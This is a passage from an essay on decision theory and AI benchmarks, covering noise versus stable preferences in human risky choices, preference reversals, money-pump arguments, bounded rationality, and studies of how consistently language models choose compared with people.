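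Noise is a better explanation for a related pattern, the common ratio effect. Many people prefer a certain $3 to an 80% chance of $4, but become more willing to gamble when both chances are halved, to 50% for the $3 and 40% for the $4. Halving the chances also halves the gap in expected utility, so the same amount of noise affects the choice more. If the noise follows a bell curve, someone who picks the safer option 84% of the time in the first version would pick it only 69% of the time in the second, with the same preferences.

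In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues tested the common ratio effect and the common consequence effect, the type of inconsistency found in Allais's problem. Their method does not depend on a particular theory of how people choose or how noise affects their choices. In new experimental data, they found systematic preferences of both kinds that noise could not explain. The evidence that the Allais paradox is real is therefore stronger than the evidence for most circular choices, and a standard built from people's actual choices between gambles would reproduce it.

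### The same options in different words

Noise is also a poor explanation for the violations of invariance in Tversky and Kahneman's question about a sure gain of $240 and a sure loss of $750. Nearly three-quarters of people chose the worse pair of options, which is more than random mistakes would produce. These mistakes also disappeared once people saw the combined options, and random mistakes would not have.

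Other framing effects are harder to separate from wavering. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. One question presented lotteries in stages, and another presented the same lotteries with the probabilities multiplied out, so that a 50% chance of a 50% chance became a 25% chance. Of the 237 students who returned for a second session, 26.1% had given different answers to the two versions.

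Spicer and colleagues found that people changed about a fifth of their choices when identical gambles came up again, so much of the 26.1% may be ordinary inconsistency rather than an effect of presentation. The two experiments used different gambles, so subtracting one figure from the other would not give the size of the framing effect. Anyone who tests the effect of wording, on people or on an AI system, needs to know how often answers change when the wording stays the same.

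### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Invariance also requires people to express the same preference however a researcher asks about it. Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, tested this with a typical pair of bets. One gave a 70% chance of 24 Chinese yuan and the other a 25% chance of 80 yuan. In experiments of this kind, many people choose the bet with the better chance of winning but put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. Far fewer do the reverse.

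Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bets and choices in gambling decisions*, explained the pattern by proposing that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards for the bet's other features. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the size of the prize has less influence. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, concluded that reversals occur mainly because people's preferences depend on whether they are asked to choose or to set a price, and especially because they overprice bets with a low chance of a large prize. They found that violations of transitivity or independence could not adequately explain the reversals.

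Preference reversals have been easy to reproduce. David Grether and Charles Plott varied the method in 1979 and still found them (Collins and James, 2015). In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) assembled 323 experiments that compared choices with valuations, most of them studies of preference reversal. The experiments included more than 30,000 choices and a similar number of valuations. In 72% of them, more people favoured the safer option when choosing than when giving valuations.

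Paul Slovic and others concluded from such results that people often have no settled preference and construct one while answering, using whatever the question makes prominent. If they are right, this is a serious problem for building AI systems that act on a user's preferences. Asking for a choice and asking for a price would produce two different preferences. Neither would be the true one, and more careful questioning would not uncover one.

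### How stable preferences can look reversed

O'Donoghue and Sprenger's team tested whether the evidence requires this conclusion. They assumed that each person places one stable value on a lottery, and that choices and stated valuations both depart from it at random, though not necessarily with the same amount of noise.

Suppose a lottery is worth $22 to someone choosing between it and a sure $20. Their choices vary around the true value with a standard deviation of $4, and their stated valuations with a standard deviation of $2. If both kinds of noise follow a bell curve, they will choose the sure $20 about 31% of the time but value the lottery at less than $20 only 16% of the time. If the two kinds of noise are also independent, they will take the sure money but value the lottery above $20 in 26% of cases, and choose the lottery but value it below $20 in 11%. This is the lopsided pattern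 that made preference reversals famous, produced here by measuring one fixed preference in two ways.

The usual test, which checks whether the two methods give the same percentage, is therefore too strict. Even if preferences are stable, the percentages will normally differ when one method is noisier than the other. But if noise is equally likely to push a person in either direction, someone who truly prefers the lottery should still favour it more than half the time by either method. The same applies to a group if preferences are spread symmetrically around the average and are unrelated to the noise. Stable preferences would then be hard to reconcile with an experiment in which most people choose the safer option but most people's valuations favour the riskier one.

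O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this test to the 323 earlier experiments and to another 424, in which the same people had given both choices and valuations. The two majorities disagreed in 45% of the first set and 23% of the second, but many of these disagreements were small enough to be due to chance. Only 20% of the first set and 12% of the second failed the test by a statistically significant margin, and the rest were compatible with stable preferences. When the researchers assumed only that each person's noise was symmetric, 3% of the first set and none of the second failed.

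Those results are weaker evidence for stable preferences than they seem. Even under the stricter assumptions, half of all possible combinations of percentages pass the test. An experiment in which 90% of people chose the safer option and 55% of valuations favoured it would pass. Researchers can use the test to show that a reversal doesn't prove preferences are unstable, but it will miss many real differences between choosing and pricing.

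### What happens with better data

The 424 experiments fell into 84 groups, which allowed a more demanding test. Within a group, participants gave a valuation for one comparison and also chose between the options at four or six different amounts. When one option is a sure sum, for example, more people take it as the sum rises. Noise makes the share of people taking it rise more gradually, but if the noise and the spread of preferences are both symmetric, noise doesn't shift the amount at which half the people take the money. Researchers can compare that amount with the average stated valuation, and can also use each person's valuation to predict that person's choices.

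O'Donoghue and colleagues also assumed that preferences and noise both follow bell curves, and then rejected the hypothesis of equal average preferences in 65 of the 84 groups with one estimation method and 69 with another, or roughly 80%. The same data had passed the weaker test because that test detects a difference only when the majority switches sides, and a shift of a few dollars in what people think a lottery is worth often isn't enough to switch the majority.

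People were more cautious when choosing in about half of the groups and more cautious when giving valuations in the other half, whereas the older research would suggest differences mainly in one direction. The direction depended largely on the type of comparison. When the options were a sure sum and a two-outcome lottery, people tended to be more cautious when choosing, by the equivalent of about $2 in average payout. When the lottery had three outcomes, they tended to be more cautious when giving valuations, by about $1.60 or $3.30, depending on the estimation method. When both options were two-outcome lotteries, neither procedure consistently made people more cautious.

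In the raw percentages, however, people looked more cautious when choosing in 80% of these 424 experiments. Noise probably explains much of this. Choices were about twice as variable as valuations. In 70% of the observations, the amount on offer was below the average valuation, so most people should have preferred the riskier option. Noisier choices would then make more people appear to want the safer one, as in the $20 example.

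The rejections may partly reflect the assumptions about bell curves, since the valuations were somewhat lopsided, with a median $2.77 above the average. But the differences between types of comparison suggest that how researchers ask affects the answer. Shi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They had people choose between the same two bets nine times, estimated the noise in choices and in valuations, and then simulated their experiment a million times. The simulations reproduced both the number of reversals and their lopsided pattern when the researchers estimated choices and valuations separately, but neither when they used a single noisy process for both tasks.

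The strongest version of the constructed-preference view, that people make up a new preference for each task, also fits these data poorly. It gives little reason to expect the preferences behind a person's choices to be related to those behind their valuations, yet the estimated minimum correlation between the two ranged from 0.31 to 0.42 in the middle half of the 84 groups. People seem to start with some stable preference, and the procedure then shifts their answer. A developer who wants to know what a user prefers would therefore do better to ask in more than one way than to treat either answer as the truth.

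### Complexity as a cause

A person may also have stable preferences but find it hard to work out which option satisfies them. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe recent theories in which people perceive an option's value imprecisely and different procedures place different demands on them. The resulting errors need not cancel out. For instance, a person who finds a three-outcome lottery hard to value might consistently price it too low but make a different error when choosing.

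If complexity is the cause, similar anomalies should appear in equally complicated tasks that involve no risk. The economist Ryan Oprea reported in 2024 that they do, which would mean that some apparent attitudes to risk are difficulties with calculation. Critics object that many participants misunderstood the riskless tasks. If so, those participants may have answered as though they were facing ordinary gambles, and the similar results would be little evidence about the cause.

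The dispute matters for human benchmarks because an AI system acting for a user should not copy the user's mistakes in working out what an option is worth. But a preference for certainty might be worth respecting, even if it breaks a rule of rational choice. Mistakes and preferences may lead to the same choices, so researchers need some way to learn which choices people would stand by.

### First answers and considered answers

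Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball gave students a first round of retirement choices, then showed them pairs of their own answers that conflicted with a rule of expected utility theory. They had split the theory into simple rules so that students could see why someone might want the two answers to agree. Each student said whether it made sense to answer both questions the same way or differently. Those who thought the answers should match could then change either answer, both or neither. When a student's choices were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A), the student could rank the options or decline to.

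People might change an answer just because an experimenter has drawn attention to it. To check for this, the researchers showed students consistent pairs of answers about as often as inconsistent ones. Students who took part in both sessions revised inconsistent answers 46.0% of the time and consistent ones only 1.9% of the time. Being asked to look again was not enough to make students change their answers, though some may still have guessed which answers the researchers would prefer.

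By the end of the second session, two to four weeks after the first, these students' rate of inconsistency had fallen from 22.4% to 8.4%, where random choices would give 50%. Circular choices fell from 38.1% of the possible cases to 5.3%. Benjamin and colleagues take this to mean that most of the original violations were mistakes. The estimated error in the students' answers shrank with each round of reconsideration, but the students did not become systematically more or less cautious.

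One kind of inconsistency did not decline. It concerned whether a choice should depend on outcomes that could have happened but did not. Such outcomes matter to anyone who expects to feel regret. Allais defended the usual answers to his own problem in a similar way, arguing that losing a gamble feels worse to someone who could have had a million dollars for certain. If people keep such a preference after they have seen the conflict, it is much harder to call it a slip.

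Greater consistency does not by itself show that the later answers are better. Practice made Spicer and colleagues' participants more consistent without leading them to choose better-paying gambles. The Cornell students had more than practice to guide them, since they could see which answers conflicted and decide whether the conflict mattered. But they were mostly aged 18 to 22 and were making hypothetical decisions about a retirement decades away. Benjamin and colleagues also warn that second thoughts can be worse than first ones, for example when someone abandons a sensible plan because a temptation is now closer.

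Whether to use people's first answers or their reconsidered ones as the standard depends on what the AI system is for. A model that predicts how people will invest should be judged against their first answers, including the inconsistent ones, because most investors never have a researcher point out their contradictions. An assistant that recommends a pension to one of these students would serve the student better by using their reconsidered answers. It should also allow for preferences that the student keeps after seeing the conflict. Forcing every answer to fit expected utility theory would correct the students' mistakes but also overrule their wish to avoid regret.

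## Does it matter if people are incoherent?

If incoherent preferences did no harm, we would have little reason to correct them or to consider people a worse benchmark because of them. The best-known argument that they do harm is the money pump, in which someone with circular preferences keeps paying for trades that bring them back to where they started.

### Paying to stand still

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic choosing between three contracts in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank costs only $500 each time, but prefers C to A because C pays $1,000 more.

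The academic starts with contract A. A corrupt dean offers to replace A with C for $20, then C with B for another $20, then B with A for a third $20. The academic accepts each time and ends up with the original contract and $60 less, at which point the dean can begin again.

An obvious reply is that a real person would see what was happening and stop. Suppose the academic knows that the dean will make exactly these three offers. The academic would pay to swap B for A at the third offer, so accepting the second would mean ending up with A and less money. The academic prefers C to that, so will pay for C and then stop trading. The academic will have spent $20 to get a contract they prefer to the first one, which is hardly exploitation.

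Gustafsson answers with a different series of offers, in which even people who think ahead lose money. The dean first invites the academic to pay $20 to keep A and end the discussion. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer to swap A for B, and if the academic refuses that too, to swap A for C. Both swaps are free. The academic would accept C at the last offer, and would therefore accept B at the second, because refusing it would lead to C. Refusing to pay would then lead to B, and the academic would rather have A, even with $20 less. So the academic pays $20 to keep a contract they could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

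The academic could escape by deciding at the start to refuse every offer. That would mean turning down C at the last offer, despite preferring it to A and having nothing else to gain or lose. Gustafsson rejects this plan on the principle that a rational choice depends only on the options still open.

Other critics doubt that anyone ever meets such a dean. But the argument is only that circular preferences would lead an otherwise rational person into such a loss in some possible situation. That may be enough to show a flaw in the preferences, just as a lock can be faulty even if no burglar tries the door. The argument doesn't show how often people lose anything.

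### The search for costs

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig looked for evidence that incoherence leaves people worse off. They found 107 articles on money pumps and similar arguments, none of which showed a person repeatedly losing money because of circular preferences. They also asked roughly 1,000 researchers for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The respondents suggested ten studies, and only one, about betting, seemed worth a closer look.

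A search of more than 1,000 articles on preference reversals and related effects found four that tested for a cost. Suppose someone chooses bet A over bet B but prices A at $3 and B at $5. An experimenter can sell this person B for $5, swap it for A, and buy A back for $3, making $2. In one experiment, nine rounds of such trades reduced the rate of reversals from 33% to below 5%. In another, all but two of 54 participants had stopped reversing their preferences after three rounds.

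Arkes and colleagues conclude that people quickly learn to avoid harmful incoherence. But the participants learned because they were losing money by being incoherent and each loss was immediate and obvious. Someone may choose a pension or a cancer treatment only once and never find out how the alternative would have turned out. Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that incoherence may do harm that researchers haven't found, particularly when so few have looked for it.

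Incoherence also left people worse off in some experiments that didn't involve a trader. In Tversky and Kahneman's pair of decisions, most people chose a combination that was worse whether they won or lost. Incoherent decisions can also harm somebody other than the person making them, such as a defendant who could lose years of freedom. Arkes and colleagues describe a study in which 27 judges, law professors and other legal professionals read realistic rape case files containing DNA evidence. When the files expressed the evidence as probabilities, 45% of the professionals voted to convict, compared with 32% when the files expressed the same evidence as numbers of people.

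Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, used records of households' food purchases to estimate how much money a trader could extract from them. If the two sets of prices kept alternating for the shopper with the apples and bread, a trader could buy each basket when it cost 8 and sell it to the shopper when it cost 10, making 4 for every 20 the shopper spent. The real households often violated the rules of consistent choice, but in most cases a trader could have extracted only a small amount.

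Larger sums may be at stake if consistency helps to explain why the more consistent Dutch households were wealthier. But in an experiment cited by Arkes and colleagues, more than 800 people answered 72 questions, and those who violated expected utility theory and made inconsistent choices over time earned more on average, even after the researchers allowed for attitudes to risk. Overall, people seem to lose little through incoherence when they can learn from their losses, but hardly anyone has measured how much they lose when they can't.

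### Judgements that fit the world

Money is only one way to judge whether people choose well. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond contrasted coherence with correspondence, meaning whether judgements fit the world. A weather forecaster's probabilities are coherent if the chances of rain and no rain add up to 100%. They correspond to the world if it rains on about 70% of the days when the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

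Coherent beliefs can be disastrously wrong. Arkes and colleagues give the example of someone who is 99% sure that HIV doesn't cause AIDS and gives a 1% chance that it does. These beliefs are coherent because the probabilities add up to 100%. The South African government of Thabo Mbeki held a similar view, and researchers estimate that its failure to provide timely treatment led to some 330,000 deaths. Someone who gave a 99.9% chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 1% chance that it doesn't would be incoherent, because the probabilities add up to 100.9%, but far closer to the truth.

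Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) compared the two standards by questioning 125 academics, almost all of them economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. They asked how common the cancer is, how often the test detects it, how often the test gives a false alarm, and how likely a man with a positive result is to have the disease. The first three answers determine what the fourth should be, so the researchers could check each person's answers for consistency as well as accuracy. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

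Despite this result, coherence is still relevant to accuracy. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain, at least one of the figures must be wrong. Changing them to 60% and 40% would improve the forecast whatever the weather. A common way to score forecasts is to add up the squared errors, so lower scores are better. If it rains, the original forecast scores 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 and the revised one 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. If it stays dry, the scores are 0.74 and 0.72. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that, on this measure, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever happens. But the improvement may be tiny compared with the gain from learning more about the weather.

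### Choices that only look inconsistent

The economist Amartya Sen described a polite dinner guest who leaves the last apple in a fruit basket but would take one if there were two. Adding a second apple seems to change the guest's preference between an apple and nothing. This breaks a standard rule of consistent choice, even though the guest consistently follows a sensible rule of manners.

A defender of coherence can reply that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different outcomes, because only the first is rude. This makes the guest's choices coherent, but the same argument could make anyone's choices coherent. The academic with circular preferences could claim that "contract A after refusing B" is a different outcome from "contract A". Gustafsson therefore proposes to treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. A test of coherence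 then depends on a judgement about what people may reasonably care about, which Allais's defenders would say includes regret. Researchers who record only whether a guest took an apple cannot tell whether the guest's choices reflect good manners or confusion.

Arkes and colleagues prefer to ask whether a way of choosing is ecologically rational, meaning that it serves a person's goals well in the environment where they use it. For example, an investor might compare two funds on the most informative factor and look at the next factor only if the funds tie on the first. Rules like this ignore most of the information and can produce circular choices. But in a study of 51 environments, 90 to 97% of comparisons had features that guarantee the rule gives the same answer as a formula weighing all the factors. When there is little data to estimate the weights, the simple rule often predicts better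 than the formula.

### Where the rules come from

The arguments so far are about whether breaking the rules of logic and probability matters, and they assume that the rules have authority. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that this authority comes from people's own intuitions about which inferences are sound. Philosophers and mathematicians have organised these intuitions into a system, and psychologists rely on the same intuitions to describe people's underlying ability to reason, so the rules and the ability have to match. Cohen concluded that an experiment can show that people get distracted, lack training or misread a question, but not that their underlying ability to reason is faulty.

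Grammar works in a similar way. An English speaker may stumble over a sentence, but English speakers in general can't be wrong about English grammar, because their usage determines what it is.

The philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett had already raised a problem with this kind of view. Many people believe, even on reflection, that a coin is more likely to land tails after a run of heads. If ordinary people's reflection determined the rules of good reasoning, this belief would be sound. Stich and Nisbett would defer instead to the considered judgement of experts.

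The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West replied to views like Cohen's with evidence about which people break the rules. Students who did badly on one reasoning task tended to do badly on others, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.40 among several of the tasks, which shouldn't happen if the errors were random slips. In a group of more than 500 students, the combined score on seven tasks correlated at 0.547 with scores on the SAT, the American college admission test.

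One of their experiments used a well-known problem about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Of 150 students, 81% rated it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. The first can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The students who made this apparent mistake scored 82 points lower on the SAT, on average, than those who avoided it. This is evidence against some critics' view that people sensibly take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, because abler students would be expected to favour the more intelligent reading.

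Stanovich and West argued that when people who understand a problem better tend to accept the textbook rule, this supports the rule. The Cornell students who revised most of their circular choices provide similar evidence. But this principle doesn't always favour the textbook rule. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky explained the arguments for and against independence, the rule that people break in the Allais paradox, people didn't tend to move towards it.

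A problem about testing for AIDS is more awkward still. One person in 1,000 has the disease, the test always detects it, and 5% of healthy people test positive. Of every 1,000 people tested, about 51 test positive and only one of them is ill, so a positive result means about a 2% chance of disease. Yet students who put the chance above 90% did better on tests of cognitive ability than those who put it below 10%. Stanovich and West took results like this as a sign that the textbook rule might not apply, but the question specified a randomly chosen person, which leaves little room for another answer. Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, similarly saw little evidence that researchers could successfully use the principle to decide between rules. The answers that abler people give seem to be useful evidence about which answer is right, but they cannot replace an argument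 for it.

### The best use of limited thought

Even people who accept every rule of coherence can't check that all their beliefs follow those rules. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances, or 3,000 beliefs in total. Comparing all 4,498,500 pairs of these beliefs, at one second each, would take 156 eight-hour days and would still miss contradictions that involve three or more beliefs. In 1955 Herbert Simon proposed studying rational behaviour that suits the information and computing capacity people really have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces this approach through economics and psychology.

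Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn this idea into a calculation. The best mental strategy, in their account, is the one with the highest value of

E[*u*(result)] − E[cost],

where the first term is the expected value of the resulting decision and the second is the expected cost of the time and effort spent on it. A strategy that sometimes produces inconsistent answers can win if a more careful one would take too long.

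This may explain why many people guess red only about 70% of the time when 70% of the cards are red. Suppose a person imagines one card and bets on its colour, and each step takes a second. They will win 58% of rounds, or 29 rounds in 100 seconds. If they instead imagined three cards and bet on the majority colour, they would win 61% of rounds, but each round would take four seconds, so they would win only about 15 in the same time. Lieder and Griffiths cite Edward Vul and colleagues, who calculated that imagining a single outcome is best when acting takes no more than three times as long as imagining. People move towards always choosing the likelier option when the prizes get larger, as the account predicts.

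Anyone who already knows that red is more common would do even better by always betting on red, which requires no imagining. The shortcut is therefore defensible only as a general habit that works well across many decisions. In experiments on planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible compromise between good decisions and time spent.

The main danger of this approach is that researchers can make almost any mistake look optimal if they choose which mental limits to assume after seeing the mistakes. Lieder and Griffiths therefore recommend measuring limits such as memory and processing speed independently. They think it is too early to say how close people come to making the best use of their minds.

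### Accuracy, reasoning and rationality

For tests of accuracy, human incoherence matters only as far as it makes people less accurate. Researchers can check diagnoses by doctors and an AI system against the diseases that patients turn out to have. If the doctors do better, they are a worthwhile benchmark even when their stated probabilities don't add up to 100%.

Human scores on reasoning tests mean different things under these theories. If most people get the Linda problem "wrong" because they reasonably read it differently, as Cohen's defenders might say, then an AI system that gives the textbook answer hasn't shown that it reasons better than they do. Stanovich and West would count the textbook answer as better reasoning and would learn more by comparing the system with the 19% of students who also gave it. Lieder and Griffiths's approach suggests giving people enough time and a reason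 to think hard, since a quick answer may reflect a sensible decision not to put effort into a puzzle. Their approach also gives no reason to build human shortcuts into a computer with different limits.

The disagreement is deepest over rationality itself. If Cohen is right, human judgement sets the standard, so an AI system could be more rational than people only by making fewer slips. If money-pump arguments succeed, the standard doesn't depend on how people choose, and an average person is a poor benchmark for it, just as an average pupil's sums are a poor benchmark for arithmetic. Arkes and colleagues would judge both people and AI systems by how well they achieve their goals, so a perfect score for coherence would prove little. But even by that test, coherence might matter more for an AI system than for a person. People in the trading experiments stopped reversing their preferences after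 a few losses, whereas a shopping agent that didn't learn from its losses could make the same bad trade for thousands of customers.

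## Do language models choose more consistently than people?

In 2023 a language model scored higher than people on GARP, which tests whether the same preferences could explain every purchase in a set. For *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, researchers gave GPT-3.5, the model that then powered ChatGPT, sets of 25 budget decisions. In each decision, the model divided 100 points between two goods whose prices varied. The goods were two risky investments, money today and money in a month, money for the decision-maker and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each set 100 times. They also recruited 347 Americans and assigned each to the original task or one of two variations. The table shows average scores on the CCEI, where 1 means no violations of GARP.

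| Decision | People, original task | GPT-3.5, original task | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, list of 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

GPT-3.5 chose more consistently than people on all four original tasks, but its advantage depended on how the choices were presented. The original prompt stated how many units one point would buy. When the researchers instead stated how many points one unit cost, which left the budgets unchanged, the model's consistency scores fell sharply. In the sharing task, it even tended to buy more of whatever had become more expensive. Its scores also fell when it had to pick from 11 listed divisions of the points. Both changes made people less consistent on some tasks too, but GPT-3.5's scores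 fell further.

OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-3.5. On a similar test in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), versions of GPT and DeepSeek averaged 1.000 for choices about risk, while Qwen averaged 0.980 and Llama 0.953. People's averages in comparable experiments ranged from 0.881 to 0.980, so Qwen and Llama were within the human range and GPT and DeepSeek were above it.

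### Why high scores came easily

A test with only two goods and 25 budgets leaves few ways to be inconsistent. With two goods, inconsistent choices always include a pair in direct conflict, like the two baskets of apples and bread. With three or more, a shopper can also reveal a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A without any two purchases conflicting directly. More budgets make the test stricter too, because each new purchase can conflict with any earlier one, which can lower the CCEI but never raise it. Simple habits, such as always spending half the points on each good, also earn a perfect score.

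Random choices nearly always failed even this easy test, so GPT-3.5 was not choosing at random. But Andrews (2026) suggests in *Revealed Rationality* that tests with more goods and budgets would be more demanding, and notes that researchers can collect the data for them far more easily from models than from people.

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, tested 39 models on this larger scale. In each of 161 rounds, the models answered the same five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. Each round restricted which combinations of answers a model could give, much as prices and a budget restrict what a shopper can buy. A model passed if its answers were more consistent than 95% of randomly generated sets. Seven models passed, and about two would be expected to pass by chance. The test was harsh, because each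 round offered only 100 randomly drawn combinations, which might not have included the one a consistent model would otherwise have chosen. The models, which included versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3, are also out of date. Still, very high scores for dividing points between two goods seem to predict consistency elsewhere poorly, as they did for the Chinese supermarket customers.

A model's consistency can also depend on the role it is given. GPT-3.5's scores stayed the same when it was prompted to act as a young child, an elderly person or someone with a college education. But Andrews reports that compliance with GARP fell substantially when Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, assigned specialist roles such as biotechnology expert or economist. Andrews recommends keeping to one role throughout a test, because answers given in different roles may have no reason to be consistent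 with each other.

### Reasoning models and gambles

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 Americans on three pairs of gambles. One pair offered a choice between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain 3,500. They turned the gains into losses in half the questions, swapped the order of the gambles, and varied whether they asked the models for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a mathematical one. They asked each model every question ten times.

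To score the effect of order, they compared how often a model chose a gamble when it came first and when it came second, and subtracted the average difference from 1. A model that chose a gamble 90% of the time in one position and 40% in the other would score 0.5. They scored the effect of explanations in the same way, using the highest and lowest percentages across the three kinds of request. For gains and losses, the score was 1 minus the average of

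|P(gain) − (1 − P(loss))|,

where P is the proportion of answers that favoured a particular gamble.

The reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), which work through a problem at length before answering, gave much the same answers regardless of order, framing or whether they were asked to explain. Conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were much more affected by these changes. People were closer to the reasoning models in how they responded to order and to framing as gains or losses.

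The result for gains and losses is weaker evidence that people choose consistently than it looks, because the formula gives a perfect score to anyone whose choice flips when gains become losses. An agent that cares only about the average payout will flip. It prefers an 80% chance of winning 5,000, worth 4,000 on average, to a certain 3,500, but would rather lose 3,500 for certain than take an 80% chance of losing 5,000. Many people do the opposite, taking the certain gain but gambling to avoid the certain loss, and they would also get a perfect score. Someone who took the certain option both times would score 0, although it is not incoherent to be cautious with both gains and losses. Winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes, so this is not a test of invariance.

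Ge and colleagues also compared the models' choices with people's and with those of an agent that always maximises the average payout. The three reasoning models' choices correlated with this agent's at 0.86 to 1, and the leading conversational models' at less than 0.5. None of the leading models chose much like people; the closest was Claude Haiku 4.5, with a correlation of 0.42. People's own choices correlated with the maximising agent's at only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend not to maximise the average payout. The study used only three pairs of gambles, so these figures may not apply to risky choices in general.

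Developers have since replaced these commercial models, but the study gives some reason to expect the same contrast among newer ones. Among models with downloadable weights, versions trained for mathematical reasoning fell into the reasoning group, while ordinary versions from the same families did not.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also found that models obeyed rules such as transitivity and independence more often when they could reason before answering. But reasoning did not make them choose like people. The models almost always preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance. People share this preference but hold it less rigidly. The models also showed the reverse of the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more once they own it.

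In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investments by producing a single letter, which gave them no chance to reason. The models' rankings were almost perfectly consistent, and all the models were risk-averse. However, a model could value an investment differently when it was moved within the list or when a third, plainly worse investment was added. These shifts changed the model's choice only when two investments were nearly tied. People are also least consistent on near-ties, although an option's position in a list is an especially poor reason to choose differently.

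### Does coherence increase with scale?

The best-known evidence that larger models have more coherent preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of events formed a cycle, where the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples.

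Mazeika and colleagues assumed that each event has an average utility *μ* for a model, and that its utility varies around that average with a standard deviation *σ*. If the variation follows a bell curve, the chance that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))),

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. This description fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found the same increase in coherence with capability when models chose between realistic tasks.

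Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much less stability. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Then they reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data. Khan and colleagues also report that some of Mazeika and colleagues' main findings did not hold when a model could say it was indifferent.

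The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Mazeika and colleagues put each pair to the models in both orders and pooled the answers. A model that always chose the first option would therefore appear indifferent between all the options rather than inconsistent. Pooling is a reasonable way to find an average preference, but a user asks a question in only one order, and the model's answer may depend on how the question is laid out even if its averages are highly coherent.

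Developers have since replaced the models used in both studies, but models are still sensitive to wording. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) tested 12 models on survey questions. For 42% of the valid combinations of model and question, measurement noise was larger than the differences between models.

### More than noise around one ranking

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that the remaining inconsistencies are not just noise around a single ranking. They had seven models compare jokes by how funny they were, cities by population, and isotopes by half-life, and choose which people a runaway car should kill. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw every pair in both orders and in four wordings.

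Suppose a model has one ranking, with equal and independent noise in its view of every item. If it usually prefers A to B and B to C, then

P(A over C) ≥ the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C).

In nearly every case, the models broke this rule by more than chance would explain, even with a single wording and order. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but would sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

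A model can break the rule and still fit Mazeika and colleagues' description, which lets the noise differ between items. Suppose that A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with almost no noise in A or B but a standard deviation of 5 in C. A model would then choose A over B almost every time but A over C only about 66% of the time, which breaks the rule even though the model has a single ranking. But even large noise of this kind could not make its majority choices run in a circle, because the model would always choose the item with the higher average more than half the time. If circles like the one involving the athlete are too pronounced to be accidents of sampling, they count against both versions of the single ranking.

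Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several coherent rankings and that different answers come from different rankings. The adviser who taught in a different building each day had circular majority choices for the same reason. In most cases, this account predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did. The gain was largest for half-lives and the runaway car.

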